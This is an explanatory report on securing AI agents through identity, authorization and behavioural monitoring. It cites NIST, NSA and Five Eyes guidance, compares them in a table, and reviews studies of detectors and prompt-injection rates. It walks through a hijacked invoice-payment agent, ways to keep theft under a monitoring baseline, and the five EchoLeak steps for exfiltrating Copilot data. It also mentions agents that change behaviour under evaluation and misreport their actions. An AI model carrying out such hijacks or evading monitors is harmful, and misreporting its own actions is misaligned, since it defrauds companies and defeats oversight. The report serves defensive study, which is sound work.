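NIST has so far asked more questions about AI agents than it has answered. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed such a project for agents in a non-binding concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April.

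On identity and authentication, they ask what information an agent's identity should include, whether that information should be fixed or change with the task, and what counts as strong authentication. On authorization, they ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They also ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey its intent, and how to handle delegation from a person.

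Data can become more sensitive when an agent combines it. Suppose the warehouse clerk may see how many boxes Northfield delivered and the total the company paid, but not the price per box. An agent that divides the total by the number of boxes gives her the price, even though each request was within her permissions. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge how sensitive such a result is and whether the user may see it.

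Zero-trust frameworks also address how to prevent prompt injection and, separately, how to limit the damage after it succeeds. Access control can help more with the second task. For example, a limit of $5,000 per payment doesn't stop an agent from being misled by a malicious email, but it caps each payment the agent makes as a result.

Tracking data flows is one of the paper's five areas of interest. Booth and colleagues propose recording the origin of user prompts and other inputs to support "policy decisions regarding actions to be taken by an AI Agent". This goes beyond the Five Eyes recommendation because the data's origin could influence the access decision as well as appear in a log. The tracking is still only a possible topic for the project, and they do not specify a method.

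The standards under consideration include OAuth, MCP, SPIFFE, SCIM and Next Generation Access Control (NGAC). NGAC represents users, objects and policies as a connected graph, supports delegation, and can update a policy in response to an event. It would help decide what an agent may do, while the others mostly identify the agent or convey its authority.

### What NIST leaves out

The proposed project would cover agents that an organisation runs internally. Its examples are agents that help staff with everyday work, analyse security information, or develop and deploy software. The first phase would exclude "external agents from untrusted sources", although NIST may cover agents used by the public or by individuals later.

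Suppose Northfield starts using its own agent to send invoices and answer questions about them. The company's accounts-payable agent is still within the scope of NIST's project, but Northfield's agent may not be. If it isn't, the company would have to work out for itself how to identify Northfield's agent and how much to believe it. The fraudster's email is still in scope because it is data that the company's own agent reads.

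Starting with internal agents is sensible because an organisation can control their accounts and see their logs. This leaves the harder half of the problem, agents run by other organisations, for later, though companies that exchange invoices automatically will soon have agents on both sides.

The NCCoE has published a summary of the comments it received on its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project, along with an online hub for the project's resources. It now reviews feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline. It still lists the project as soliciting comments and calls it a potential one, so a guide that companies can follow is probably some way off. NIST is also running a series of blog posts on the subject. The first, published in August, was the post on stolen and forgotten credentials described earlier. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management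 Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

### Control overlays and "Super Intelligence"

Another NIST project concerns overlays, which adapt NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. It could eventually have more influence because federal agencies already have to choose controls from that catalogue, which contains the rules on account management and least privilege quoted earlier. An overlay for agents could, for example, explain how an auditor should judge whether an agent has more access than its task needs.

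NIST has proposed two control overlays for AI agents, one for single agents and one for systems of several agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the other three planned overlays cover assistants based on language models, predictive systems, and AI developers. NIST published a concept paper for all five in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive systems overlay in January 2026. It has not listed a draft of either agent overlay.

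The accounts-payable system shows why NIST might want to treat single-agent and multi-agent cases separately. With a single agent, an auditor can compare the agent's permissions with its job. If one agent reads information and passes it to a second agent that makes payments, neither agent's permissions look excessive alone, so the auditor also has to examine what passes between them.

Anyone looking for these documents now has to search for both "AI agents" and "SI agents". On 29 September 2026, an executive order on "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" directed US departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST renamed the overlay project on 20 October but left earlier publications unchanged, so the February concept paper still uses "AI agents" while the project's website uses "SI agents". The new name does not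 limit the overlays to systems more capable than people.

### Industry and European rules

For help identifying threats, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners refer organisations to industry resources, including those of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. OWASP's list of ten major risks for agentic applications has separate entries for hijacking an agent's goals and for abusing its identity or privileges. The distinction is useful because the fraudster's email hijacks the agent's goals without stealing a credential. But because the list consists of risks and suggested defences, a company cannot comply with it as it would with a law.

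The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it contains little about managing an agent's permissions. Its article on cybersecurity requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave, but does not prescribe least privilege or a check on each action. The act does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so this requirement probably would not apply to the accounts-payable agent.

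### Seven questions compared

The table below compares the three most relevant documents. "Recommended" means that a document advises a control, and "asked" means that it raises the control as a question or a topic for study. No entry is "required" because all three documents are voluntary. The NSA entries apply to software and devices in general unless they specify otherwise. The table omits the agent overlays because NIST has not published drafts to compare.

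| Question | NSA's guidelines | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Booth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each agent have a distinct identity? | Recommended for non-person entities, though policy may allow shared certificates | Recommended, with separate keys or certificates for each agent | Asked |
| How does it authenticate? | Recommended: X.509 certificates | Recommended: mutual TLS, and fresh proof before privileged calls | Asked |
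| How does a person or agent delegate authority? | Absent | Recommended: expiry times and a record of each grant | Asked |
| Does the system check each action? | Recommended as a general principle | Recommended: a central decision on each request | Asked, as part of how zero trust applies to agents |
| Does it check the purpose of the action? | Absent | Recommended: compare objectives and stated intentions with approved tasks and behaviour | Asked |
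| Does it check the origin of the data behind the action? | Absent | Recommended for the agent's own judgment and for logs, but absent from the access decision | Asked |
| Does the organisation monitor behaviour? | Recommended, mainly for users and devices | Recommended: behavioural baselines that can trigger alerts or pauses | Absent, apart from questions about logging |

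## Behavioural analytics and its assumptions about people

A hijacked agent can have a valid identity and stay within its permissions, so zero-trust guidance also calls for monitoring how accounts behave. The usual tool is user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that learns what is normal for each account and flags departures from it. UEBA began as a way to monitor employees, and several of its standard warning signs depend on facts about people, such as their inability to be in two cities at once.

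### How UEBA builds a baseline

According to IEEE's *User Behavior Analytics*, the method emerged in the early 2010s, when organisations recognised that a secure perimeter does not stop threats that use legitimate accounts. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* credits the research firm Gartner with coining the longer name in 2015. Entities include servers, routers and other connected devices.

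The software gathers logs from laptops, servers, networks and applications, and extracts features of each account's activity. For the finance employee, these might be the hours she works, the places and devices she logs in from, and the number of files she reads. The software can also compare her with a peer group of people in the same role. After a few weeks, it has a baseline, a statistical description of her normal activity.

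It can then score new activity in several ways. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a design that starts with two simple ones. One is novelty: the system flags a combination it never saw while learning, such as her account with an unfamiliar laptop. The other is the z-score, which expresses a volume *x* as its distance from the account's average *μ*, in units of the standard deviation *σ*:

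z = (x − μ) / σ

If an employee reads 40 files an hour on average, with a standard deviation of 10, an hour in which she reads 90 has a z-score of 5. A company might set the alarm to go off above 3. If her hourly counts followed a normal distribution, about one hour in 740 would exceed that threshold by chance. That would mean a false alarm roughly once every 18 working weeks for her, but once a month for an account that runs around the clock.

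The same design has two more elaborate methods. An isolation forest combines several measures of each hour, including refused requests, destinations and the share of activity outside office hours. It repeatedly splits the data at random and flags the hours that end up alone after few splits. A sequence model tracks the order of events and raises an alarm when the next event is not among the most likely.

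### From a score to an access decision

In NIST's trust algorithm, described earlier, the policy engine adds up weighted values, and the behaviour score can be one of them. NSA's *Visibility and Analytics Pillar* suggests a scale from 0 to 100. A score up to 30 is normal, 31 to 70 is medium risk and leads to a log entry for review or a minor alert, and a score above 70 triggers an immediate response. Suppose the company gives 45 points for the unusual number of files, 20 for a new laptop and 15 for a late hour. The employee's total is then 80, and the decision point can end her session.

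Palo Alto Networks gives an example of scoring at login. Someone on a known device in the office at 10:00 logs in as usual. If they use a new device on home Wi-Fi at 21:00, the system asks for a fingerprint or an approval on their phone. It refuses a login from an unknown address abroad at 3:00 and alerts the security team.

The middle option, asking for stronger proof, is awkward for agents. An agent has no fingerprint, so the request has to go to a person, which risks the consent fatigue discussed earlier. Without that option, the company must either let a doubtful session continue or stop the agent's work.

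### Whom NSA's baselines cover

Several activities in Phase Two of NSA's guidelines deal with baselines. In Activity 1.6.1, an organisation installs UEBA and a user-monitoring tool, and connects both to its identity provider and the Master User Record, which brings together all of one person's accounts and credentials. NSA suggests alarms for unusual login locations, "impossible travel" between two logins, and excessive access requests. The monitoring tool can record keystrokes and screen captures.

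In Activity 7.3.2, the organisation analyses its logs to find each account's usual login times and access patterns, and decides how often to recalculate them. In Activity 7.2.5, it chooses which attributes to track. For people, NSA lists login behaviour, location, working hours and access patterns. For non-person entities, it lists network communication, installed software, expected workloads and interactions with other services.

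So the baselines officially cover software as well as people, and an AI agent falls under the second list. NSA does not apply the division consistently. In an earlier activity on log analysis, it tells organisations to record login locations and working hours for both people and non-person entities, and Activity 7.3.2 is called "Establish User Baseline Behavior". In NSA's scenarios for these capabilities, the suspicious account always belongs to a person, who typically logs in at an odd hour or from an odd place. In one scenario, the intruder fails a biometric check. NSA has not yet published guidelines for Phase Three, which includes a separate activity for monitoring entities as well as the next step in monitoring users.

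The list for non-person entities suits a server better than an agent. The accounts-payable agent's installed software and most of its network traffic look the same before and after it reads the fraudster's email. Its interactions with other services are more useful for detecting the change, if the organisation logs them in enough detail. *Dynamic Reasoning* includes more specific features for non-human identities, such as a first connection to an outside destination or a dataset being read by an identity that hasn't read it before.

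### One place, human speed and office hours

The impossible-travel alarm calculates speed by dividing the distance between two logins by the time between them. Suppose the ten month-end copies of the accounts-payable agent share an identity, and the cloud provider runs some in Frankfurt and some in Virginia, about 6,500 km away. If two copies log in a minute apart, the agent appears to travel at 390,000 km an hour. The alarm is meaningless here, so the company would have to switch it off for agents.

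For an AI agent, a company could replace the alarm for unusual locations with a list of machines on which the agent may run. This restriction is stricter than any a company could impose on a travelling employee, and it works well against a thief who uses a stolen credential from another machine. It doesn't stop prompt injection, because the manipulated agent is still running on its own server.

Speed causes a subtler problem, because an agent can set off an alarm simply by working faster than a person. Suppose the employee runs an unregistered agent under her own login, and it reads 4,000 files in an hour. Her baseline is 40 files an hour with a standard deviation of 10, so the z-score is 396. The alarm correctly indicates that she isn't reading the files herself, and this is one of the few ways to discover an unregistered agent. But it will sound every hour that the agent works, whether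 or not anything is wrong.

The company therefore registers the agent and gives it a baseline of its own, with a mean of 3,000 files an hour and a standard deviation of 1,500. Now someone tricks the agent into copying 500 confidential contracts during an otherwise average hour:

z = (3,500 − 3,000) / 1,500 ≈ 0.33

Nobody would investigate such a low score, yet the same 500 extra files in an average hour would have scored 50 on the employee's baseline. On the agent's baseline, a thief could take up to 4,500 extra files in an average hour without triggering an alarm set at 3.

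The company might solve this by tracking files per invoice, if the agent's volume varies mainly because the number of invoices does. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices in that hour and normally averages 3.0 files per invoice, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The theft raises the ratio to 3.5, for a z-score of 5. But someone has to know the job well enough to choose that ratio, and the detector needs a trustworthy count of invoices.

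Attackers can also exploit retraining. The NSA recommends profiles that update as new trends emerge, so a theft that grows slowly enough can become part of the baseline. This can happen with employees too, but a person can plausibly open only so many files in an hour.

The assumption that users keep regular working hours is the easiest to drop. An agent that works at all hours has no unusual hour, so the company loses a signal that works well for people. Timing is still partly useful for an agent that runs on a schedule. For example, if an agent that normally makes copies at month-end starts making them on the 12th, the company should investigate.

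### Stable habits and similar colleagues

A baseline is useful only if future behaviour resembles past behaviour. For agents, how closely it does depends on their design. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of designs. At one end, a developer fixes the workflow and the agent uses a known set of tools. At the other, the language model determines the workflow as it runs and can use arbitrary tools. A fixed-workflow agent should behave about as regularly as a payroll program, while a flexible one can produce a new pattern whenever it gets a new kind of task.

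The accounts-payable agent is somewhere between the two. Its job rarely changes, but the steps it takes vary when a price doesn't match the contract. If Northfield redesigns its invoices, the agent may need several extra searches for each one, and a detector cannot easily tell those searches from the start of an attack.

A change of model can have a larger effect. NSA tells organisations to adjust baselines when an account's role or responsibilities change, which works for an employee who moves to procurement. But an agent can get a new model or prompt while its role and identity stay the same, as happens in Microsoft's Foundry. Its old baseline then describes a configuration that no longer exists. The organisation can collect a new baseline, with weak detection in the meantime, or keep the old one and accept false alarms.

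A helper agent that runs for ten seconds has no history, so the company would have to pool the logs of all its contract readers and compare each one with the pool. This peer-group method should in one respect work better for agents than for staff. NSA recommends baselines for each role because people in the same job tend to do similar things. Ten copies of one agent have the same prompt, tools and model, so they are probably more alike than ten accountants. If one copy reads a malicious email and starts opening unrelated contracts, it will stand out from the others.

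But the copies also share their weaknesses. If a fraudster sends the same email to a hundred mailboxes, every copy that reads it may react in the same way, whereas ten accountants are unlikely to all fall for it in the same minute. A faulty update can also change all ten copies at once. When the whole group's behaviour changes together, comparing the copies with one another shows nothing unusual.

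### Misuse that resembles normal work

A thief with the employee's password usually doesn't know where the valuable files are. He searches, opens systems she never uses and is refused access, all of which UEBA can detect. An attacker who uses prompt injection takes over an agent that already has the right tools and routinely uses them. The accounts-payable agent's $4,900 payment to the fraudster therefore looks much like its other payments. This fits the Five Eyes agencies' remark that detection models are typically tuned to normal behaviour and so miss deception until a confirmed anomaly appears.

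Only the account number is new. A detector that tracks pairs of suppliers and bank accounts would flag it, but would also flag every supplier that really changes banks. *Dynamic Reasoning* calls behaviour-based detection the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. That claim is too strong here, because the rule described earlier, which compares the destination account with the one in the contract, would also stop the payment.

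Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much worse a detector performs when it cannot see the content of tool calls. The main dataset contains 605 normal agent sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker manipulated a tool's input, output or both. The sessions cover 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. One version of the detector received only metadata, meaning the name of each tool, a numerical code for its arguments and the length of its response. Another received sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and responses.

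Zavrak scores the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. The results depended heavily on whether the detector had already seen the tasks during training:

| What the detector sees | New tasks | Tasks also used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Content | 0.891 | 0.992 |

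Detectors using metadata alone did only a little better than chance on new tasks. The scores in the right-hand column are misleadingly high because a detector can memorise which tools go with which task. A company's agents will keep meeting new tasks, so the left-hand column is more realistic.

These numbers are for one type of neural network. The best detectors combined many decision trees and, when they used content, reached 0.975 on new tasks. Zavrak also represented each session as a graph, with a link wherever part of one tool's output reappeared in a later call. In the invented case, a link could connect the account number in the fraudster's email to the one in the payment request. But the decision trees did better without the graph.

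Results may well be worse in a company. The normal sessions came from eight language models, while the attacks all targeted one, so a detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's style. 82% of the attacks manipulated both the input and the output of tools, which is probably easier to notice than an ordinary payment with one wrong number. Zavrak's detector also classifies a session only after it has ended, which is suitable for an audit but too late to stop a fraudulent payment.

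### Fear of discipline

Monitoring also deters employees from misuse. Someone who knows the company records her keystrokes has a good reason not to copy the customer list, even if the detector would have missed it. It is hard to measure how much of UEBA's value comes from deterrence, because deterred misuse does not appear in the logs.

An agent has no salary or career to lose. The company can disable it to limit further damage, but that gives the agent's other copies no reason to behave. The people around the agent, such as an insider who tells it to delete logs, can still be deterred as long as the record shows who gave the instruction. Company discipline still does little to deter outside fraudsters.

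The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents based on language models may change their behaviour during evaluation. An agent's record in a test environment may therefore not represent what it does later, which is a reason to build the baseline from logs of real work.

### Two hijacked sessions in ten thousand

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and attackers hijack two of them. The detector catches 90% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. On an average day, that gives:

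true alarms = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms = 9,998 × 0.01 ≈ 100

Fewer than 2% of the alarms are real. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 17 hours a day. If the system blocks flagged sessions automatically, it interrupts about 100 legitimate tasks a day to stop one or two attacks. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.018%.

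Checking each action separately can cause more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of normal tool calls and its errors are independent, it will flag about 39% of normal 50-call sessions at least once.

The same arithmetic applies to employees, but people have fewer sessions, and an analyst can telephone them. Asking an employee whether they logged in from Lisbon last night often settles the matter. An analyst can question an agent too, but an agent that has accepted a fraudster's email as genuine will repeat its false claim that the supplier has changed banks.

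One remedy is to check only the sessions where an attack could do harm. Suppose just 500 of the daily sessions both read outside email and use the payment system, including the two hijacked ones. The same detector then gives about five false alarms a day, and roughly one alarm in four is real. This improvement comes entirely from knowing which data reached which tool.

### Results for agent detectors

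Zavrak summarises several other studies, whose results vary widely. One used 35,000 synthetic traces of agent activity and wrongly flagged 66.7% of normal cases. At that rate, the company would get more than 6,600 false alarms a day. Another looked for failures that produce no error message and detected up to 98% of them from 16 features of each trace. A system called MindGuard identified manipulated tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it needs the language model's attention weights, which a company that rents its model usually can't access.

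The method in *TraceAegis* (2025) is closer to a baseline. It extracts stable units of work from an agent's records and checks whether new activity meets the conditions for each unit. On the paper's own benchmark, which includes an agent that sorts patients for a clinic, it beat five general-purpose language models. Zavrak reports an F1 score above 0.94 for the method and notes that it needs labelled templates for each scenario.

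F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real. Because the second share depends on how common attacks are, a high F1 on a benchmark may be a poor predictor of performance in daily use. The invented detector above, with its 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would have an F1 of 0.94 on a test in which half the sessions were attacks, but about 0.03 on the company's real traffic. Attacks made up 86% of the sessions in Zavrak's main dataset, though AUROC, unlike F1, does not depend on that share.

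Some detectors look for mistakes as well as attacks. *TrajAD* (2026) concerns agents that invent invalid tool parameters, loop endlessly or take unnecessary steps. Its detector checks an agent's record periodically during a task. If a step is abnormal, the system halts the agent before the next one and can return it to the point of the error. For payments, this is much more useful than a check at the end. However, the checks require a language model, which adds cost and delay.

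Commercial descriptions of UEBA are broader and less informative about agents. Microsoft acknowledges that UEBA can cause false alarms and privacy concerns when organisations implement it badly. It divides UEBA into analytics for users and analytics for entities, and an agent could fall into either group. An agent with its own identity looks like an entity, but if it also has a user account for its mailbox, part of its activity looks like a person's. A detector that scores the two accounts separately might not link an unusual email in one to an ordinary payment in the other. NSA's advice to link all of a person's accounts would be just as useful for agents.

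### Agents with narrow jobs

There is a reasonable case that agents are easier to profile than people. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that programmed objectives and constraints make agents more predictable in some respects but also allow more sophisticated evasion. *The Agent Behavior* (2025) goes further, arguing that agents keep rigorously consistent patterns and log their complete chains of decisions, whereas people try to minimise effort in repetitive tasks and do not always act as they intend.

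That description fits a conventional program better than an agent whose language model chooses each step, but it is partly right about narrow agents. Holidays, hobbies and office friendships don't complicate the accounts-payable agent's logs. If the company declares that the agent has four tools, any call to a fifth is suspicious, even without a learning period. A sequence model could also learn that the agent always looks up the contract before it releases a payment, and raise an alarm if it doesn't. The fraudster's email might well cause the agent to skip that step, though a careful fraudster would tell the agent to look up the contract first.

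The logs are also better for agents than for employees. UEBA usually infers what an employee was trying to do from the files she opened. For an agent, the company can record the instructions it received and every tool call, with its arguments and the response. Zavrak's results suggest that this content is very useful. The model's own explanation of its actions is less reliable, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can misrepresent what they have done. A log with the full text of invoices, contracts and emails is also a valuable target, so the company has to protect it at least as well as the originals.

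A narrow job also makes some of the profiling unnecessary. If the agent should never call a fifth tool, the company can block the call, which prevents the action and takes no analyst's time. If a payment should always follow a contract lookup, the payment system can require the lookup first. Statistical detection is most needed for behaviour that nobody can specify in advance, which is also where agents are hardest to predict.

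## Whether better identity fixes the permission model

A company that blocks its agent's fifth tool, or requires a contract lookup before every payment, has moved from monitoring for unusual behaviour to changing what the agent may do. How far it can go depends on what a permission can express, and most systems still use a permission model from around 1970.

### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, describes access control as a table called the access matrix. Each row belongs to a domain, which is a context with its own set of powers, such as one user's account. Each column belongs to an object that needs protection, such as a file. The entry where they cross lists what that domain may do with that object. Part of the invented company's matrix might be:

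| | Payment system | Contract database | Supplier mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance employee | Release up to $50,000 | Read | Read, send |
| Accounts-payable agent | Release up to $5,000 | Read | Read, send |
| Contract reader | Nothing | Read | Nothing |

Lampson's own entries are single words such as "read" and "write". The payment limits are the kind of condition that later systems added. If *A[s, o]* is the entry for subject *s* and object *o*, the rule for an action *a* is:

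permit if a ∈ A[s, o]

Most entries in a real matrix are empty, so systems don't store the whole table. They store either each column as an access control list or each row as a list of capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it.

Lampson gave each right a "copy flag", which controls whether its holder may pass it on, because otherwise an "undebugged subordinate" program could give access away. If the flag is not set on the accounts-payable agent's right to release payments, the agent cannot pass that right to its contract reader.

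Giving the agent its own identity adds a row in this model, which is better than letting it use the employee's row because the new row can have a lower limit. But the entries are the same kind as before, and none includes a reason for using a right. Whoever holds the right to release payments can use it for any payment within the limit. Companies have always relied on the employee's judgment to choose which bills to pay, and a stranger can more easily influence an agent's judgment from a distance.

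### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about a program that misused a right it properly held. The story took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file where it would write debugging information.

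Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics in a file called STAT in its own directory, SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write to any file there. SYSX also held BILL, the file with the company's billing information. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler could write to files in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records.

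The customer never had the right to change BILL. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the customer for the debugging output and from Tymshare for the statistics, but no way to indicate which it meant to use. The lecture slides *Confused Deputy* attribute the problem to "ambient authority", which applies to whatever a program does without the program having to choose it for a particular action.

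The obvious repairs did not work well. The compiler could have refused to write to BILL, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. It could not refuse to write to the whole directory, because some people had good reason to send output there. Tymshare added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two authorities. By the end, Hardy's written rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

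He concluded that systems should use capabilities. The customer would then pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A customer without a capability for BILL could not pass one, so the compiler would never have to check whether the request was proper.

The accounts-payable agent's right to release payments resembles the compiler's licence, since it works for any account number that anyone supplies. The compiler's programmers, however, knew which line of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have marked each with the right authority. An agent's language model processes the employee's instructions and a stranger's email together, and may mistakenly report that it is paying an account on the employee's authority when the number came from the email.

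The delegation rule, which permits only what the user, the agent and the task all allow, doesn't solve this either. It works when a warehouse clerk asks the agent for a contract, because the clerk is a principal with her own permissions. But the sender of an email isn't a principal in the company's system, so the system attributes the sender's request to the employee.

### The sceptical argument

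The case against relying on identity can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. An access decision depends on the subject, the action, the resource and the context.
2. Text that an agent reads can change which of its permitted actions it chooses.
3. Hostile text need not change any attribute that the decision examines.
4. Therefore, a system that identifies the agent correctly will also pass the request of a hijacked agent.

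The step to the conclusion is simple mathematics. Let *φ(r)* be the attributes of a request *r* that the decision function *f* examines. If a hijacked request *r′* has the same attributes as a genuine one, the decision must be the same:

if φ(r′) = φ(r), then f(φ(r′)) = f(φ(r))

Suppose the company really owes Northfield Paper $4,800. A fraudster who has learned about the bill sends a copy of the invoice with his own bank details, and adds a note telling the accounts software to use them from now on. The agent follows the note and asks the payment system to release $4,800. The payment system then makes its checks:

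| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the agent's certificate valid, and did the agent sign this request? | Yes |
| Does the token name the employee and the agent, and has it not expired? | Yes |
| May this agent release payments? | Yes |
| Is the amount within $5,000? | Yes |
| Did the request come from the usual server in business hours? | Yes |
| Does the account belong to Northfield? | Not checked |

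A genuine request to pay the same bill would get the same answers. Even if the company gave the agent a better certificate, or shortened the certificate's lifetime to a minute, the fraudster would still receive the money.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. A reader could also accept the conclusion and still argue that identity is worth improving. The premise about what a decision depends on is hard to dispute because it describes how these systems work. The other premises depend on facts about language models and about how companies write their rules.

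### How often injected text works

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition that tested whether text can redirect an agent. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included online shopping, finance, programming and operating a web page through screenshots. In each scenario, the attacker controlled a single piece of outside material, such as an email. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it.

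The participants succeeded 8,648 times. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.8%) and least often against coding agents (2.5%). These rates exclude cases in which the agent carried out the harmful action but its reply revealed the attack. Including those cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts.

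In other respects the competition favoured the attackers. They could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn. A real fraudster wouldn't know what an accounts-payable agent had been doing, but might not need to, because most companies handle invoices in much the same way. One template, telling the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

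The competition also supports the premise about attributes. Its designers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's job. For an assistant sorting email, for example, the harmful action was marking a message about a contract deadline as read. Such an assistant must be allowed to mark messages as read, so the action would pass a permission check.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, report higher attack success rates for agents with broader powers. Their agents worked on 40 long tasks, such as fixing software or setting up a server, and could run any command in an isolated environment. The attacks appeared in places like file names, configuration files and the output of earlier commands. Across 19 models and 26,220 undefended runs, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is a poor guide to leading models, because the 19 include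 several small or old ones. On a subset of especially successful attacks, adding security instructions to the agent's prompt cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Separate filter models cut it only to about 44%.

### Repeated attempts and newer models

The success rate for a single attempt can make an agent look safer than it is, because an attacker can easily send another email. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a test by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The lower measured figures suggest that the model resists almost every attack in some scenarios and fails quickly in others, so a company would want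 to know which kind its agent faces.

Attackers can also improve their text between attempts. *IterInject* (2026) tests an automated method that rewrites an attack based on the agent's response. Across four openly available models, with 248 test cases each, the original text worked in 19 of 992 cases. Rewriting raised the total to 635, or 64%, with successes per model ranging from 86 for GLM-5.1 to 237 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A company that tests its agent only with a fixed list of known attacks could therefore greatly overestimate how well the agent resists them in practice.

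Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Models have since become much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on Anthropic's report that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for these attacks. OpenAI's rates are also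 low, though higher for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into a chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in outside content.

This is the most serious challenge to the sceptical argument. If text could no longer redirect an agent, it would not matter that the permission model cannot detect redirection. But the evidence doesn't yet show that text can't redirect agents. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what browser agents meet, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Customers also can't compare all models, because developers publish different tests. When VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers, Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and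 Google for none.

Resistance to instructions cannot stop the fraudster if he leaves out his note and prints a new account number on the invoice. The email then contains a false fact but no instruction for the model to reject. Kim and colleagues call this "malicious data injection" and treat it separately from prompt injection; one of their examples is a false value for a sensitive financial parameter. An agent that pays invoices has to take some facts from them, so its developer cannot train it to ignore their contents. The premise about text therefore holds even if prompt injection in the narrow sense goes away.

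### EchoLeak

The best-documented attack of this kind on a widely used product is EchoLeak. Researchers at Aim Security built it in January 2025 against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how one email could make Copilot leak confidential data:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. They read like a request to a human colleague, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts misses them.
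2. The employee later asks Copilot about something in the company's files. Copilot retrieves the email along with the internal documents.
3. Following the email, Copilot puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. It writes the link in a format that another filter does not recognise.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the data in it, out of the company.
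5. The software would normally load images only from approved addresses. The attacker gets round this by using an approved Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request.

Nobody had to steal a password or click on anything. The employee had logged in properly, and Copilot read only files she was allowed to read. A stronger login, or a separate identity for Copilot with the same access, would have made no difference.

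Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers made it public in June, and knew of no attack on a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak shows that what the sceptics describe is possible in a real product, but it is not evidence of how often criminals succeed.

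It is also a less clear-cut example than the invoice because, although Copilot's access to the files was proper, the permission to load images through the Teams service was too broad. A stricter rule on outgoing requests would have stopped the leak without anyone having to work out why Copilot made the request.

### Narrower grants

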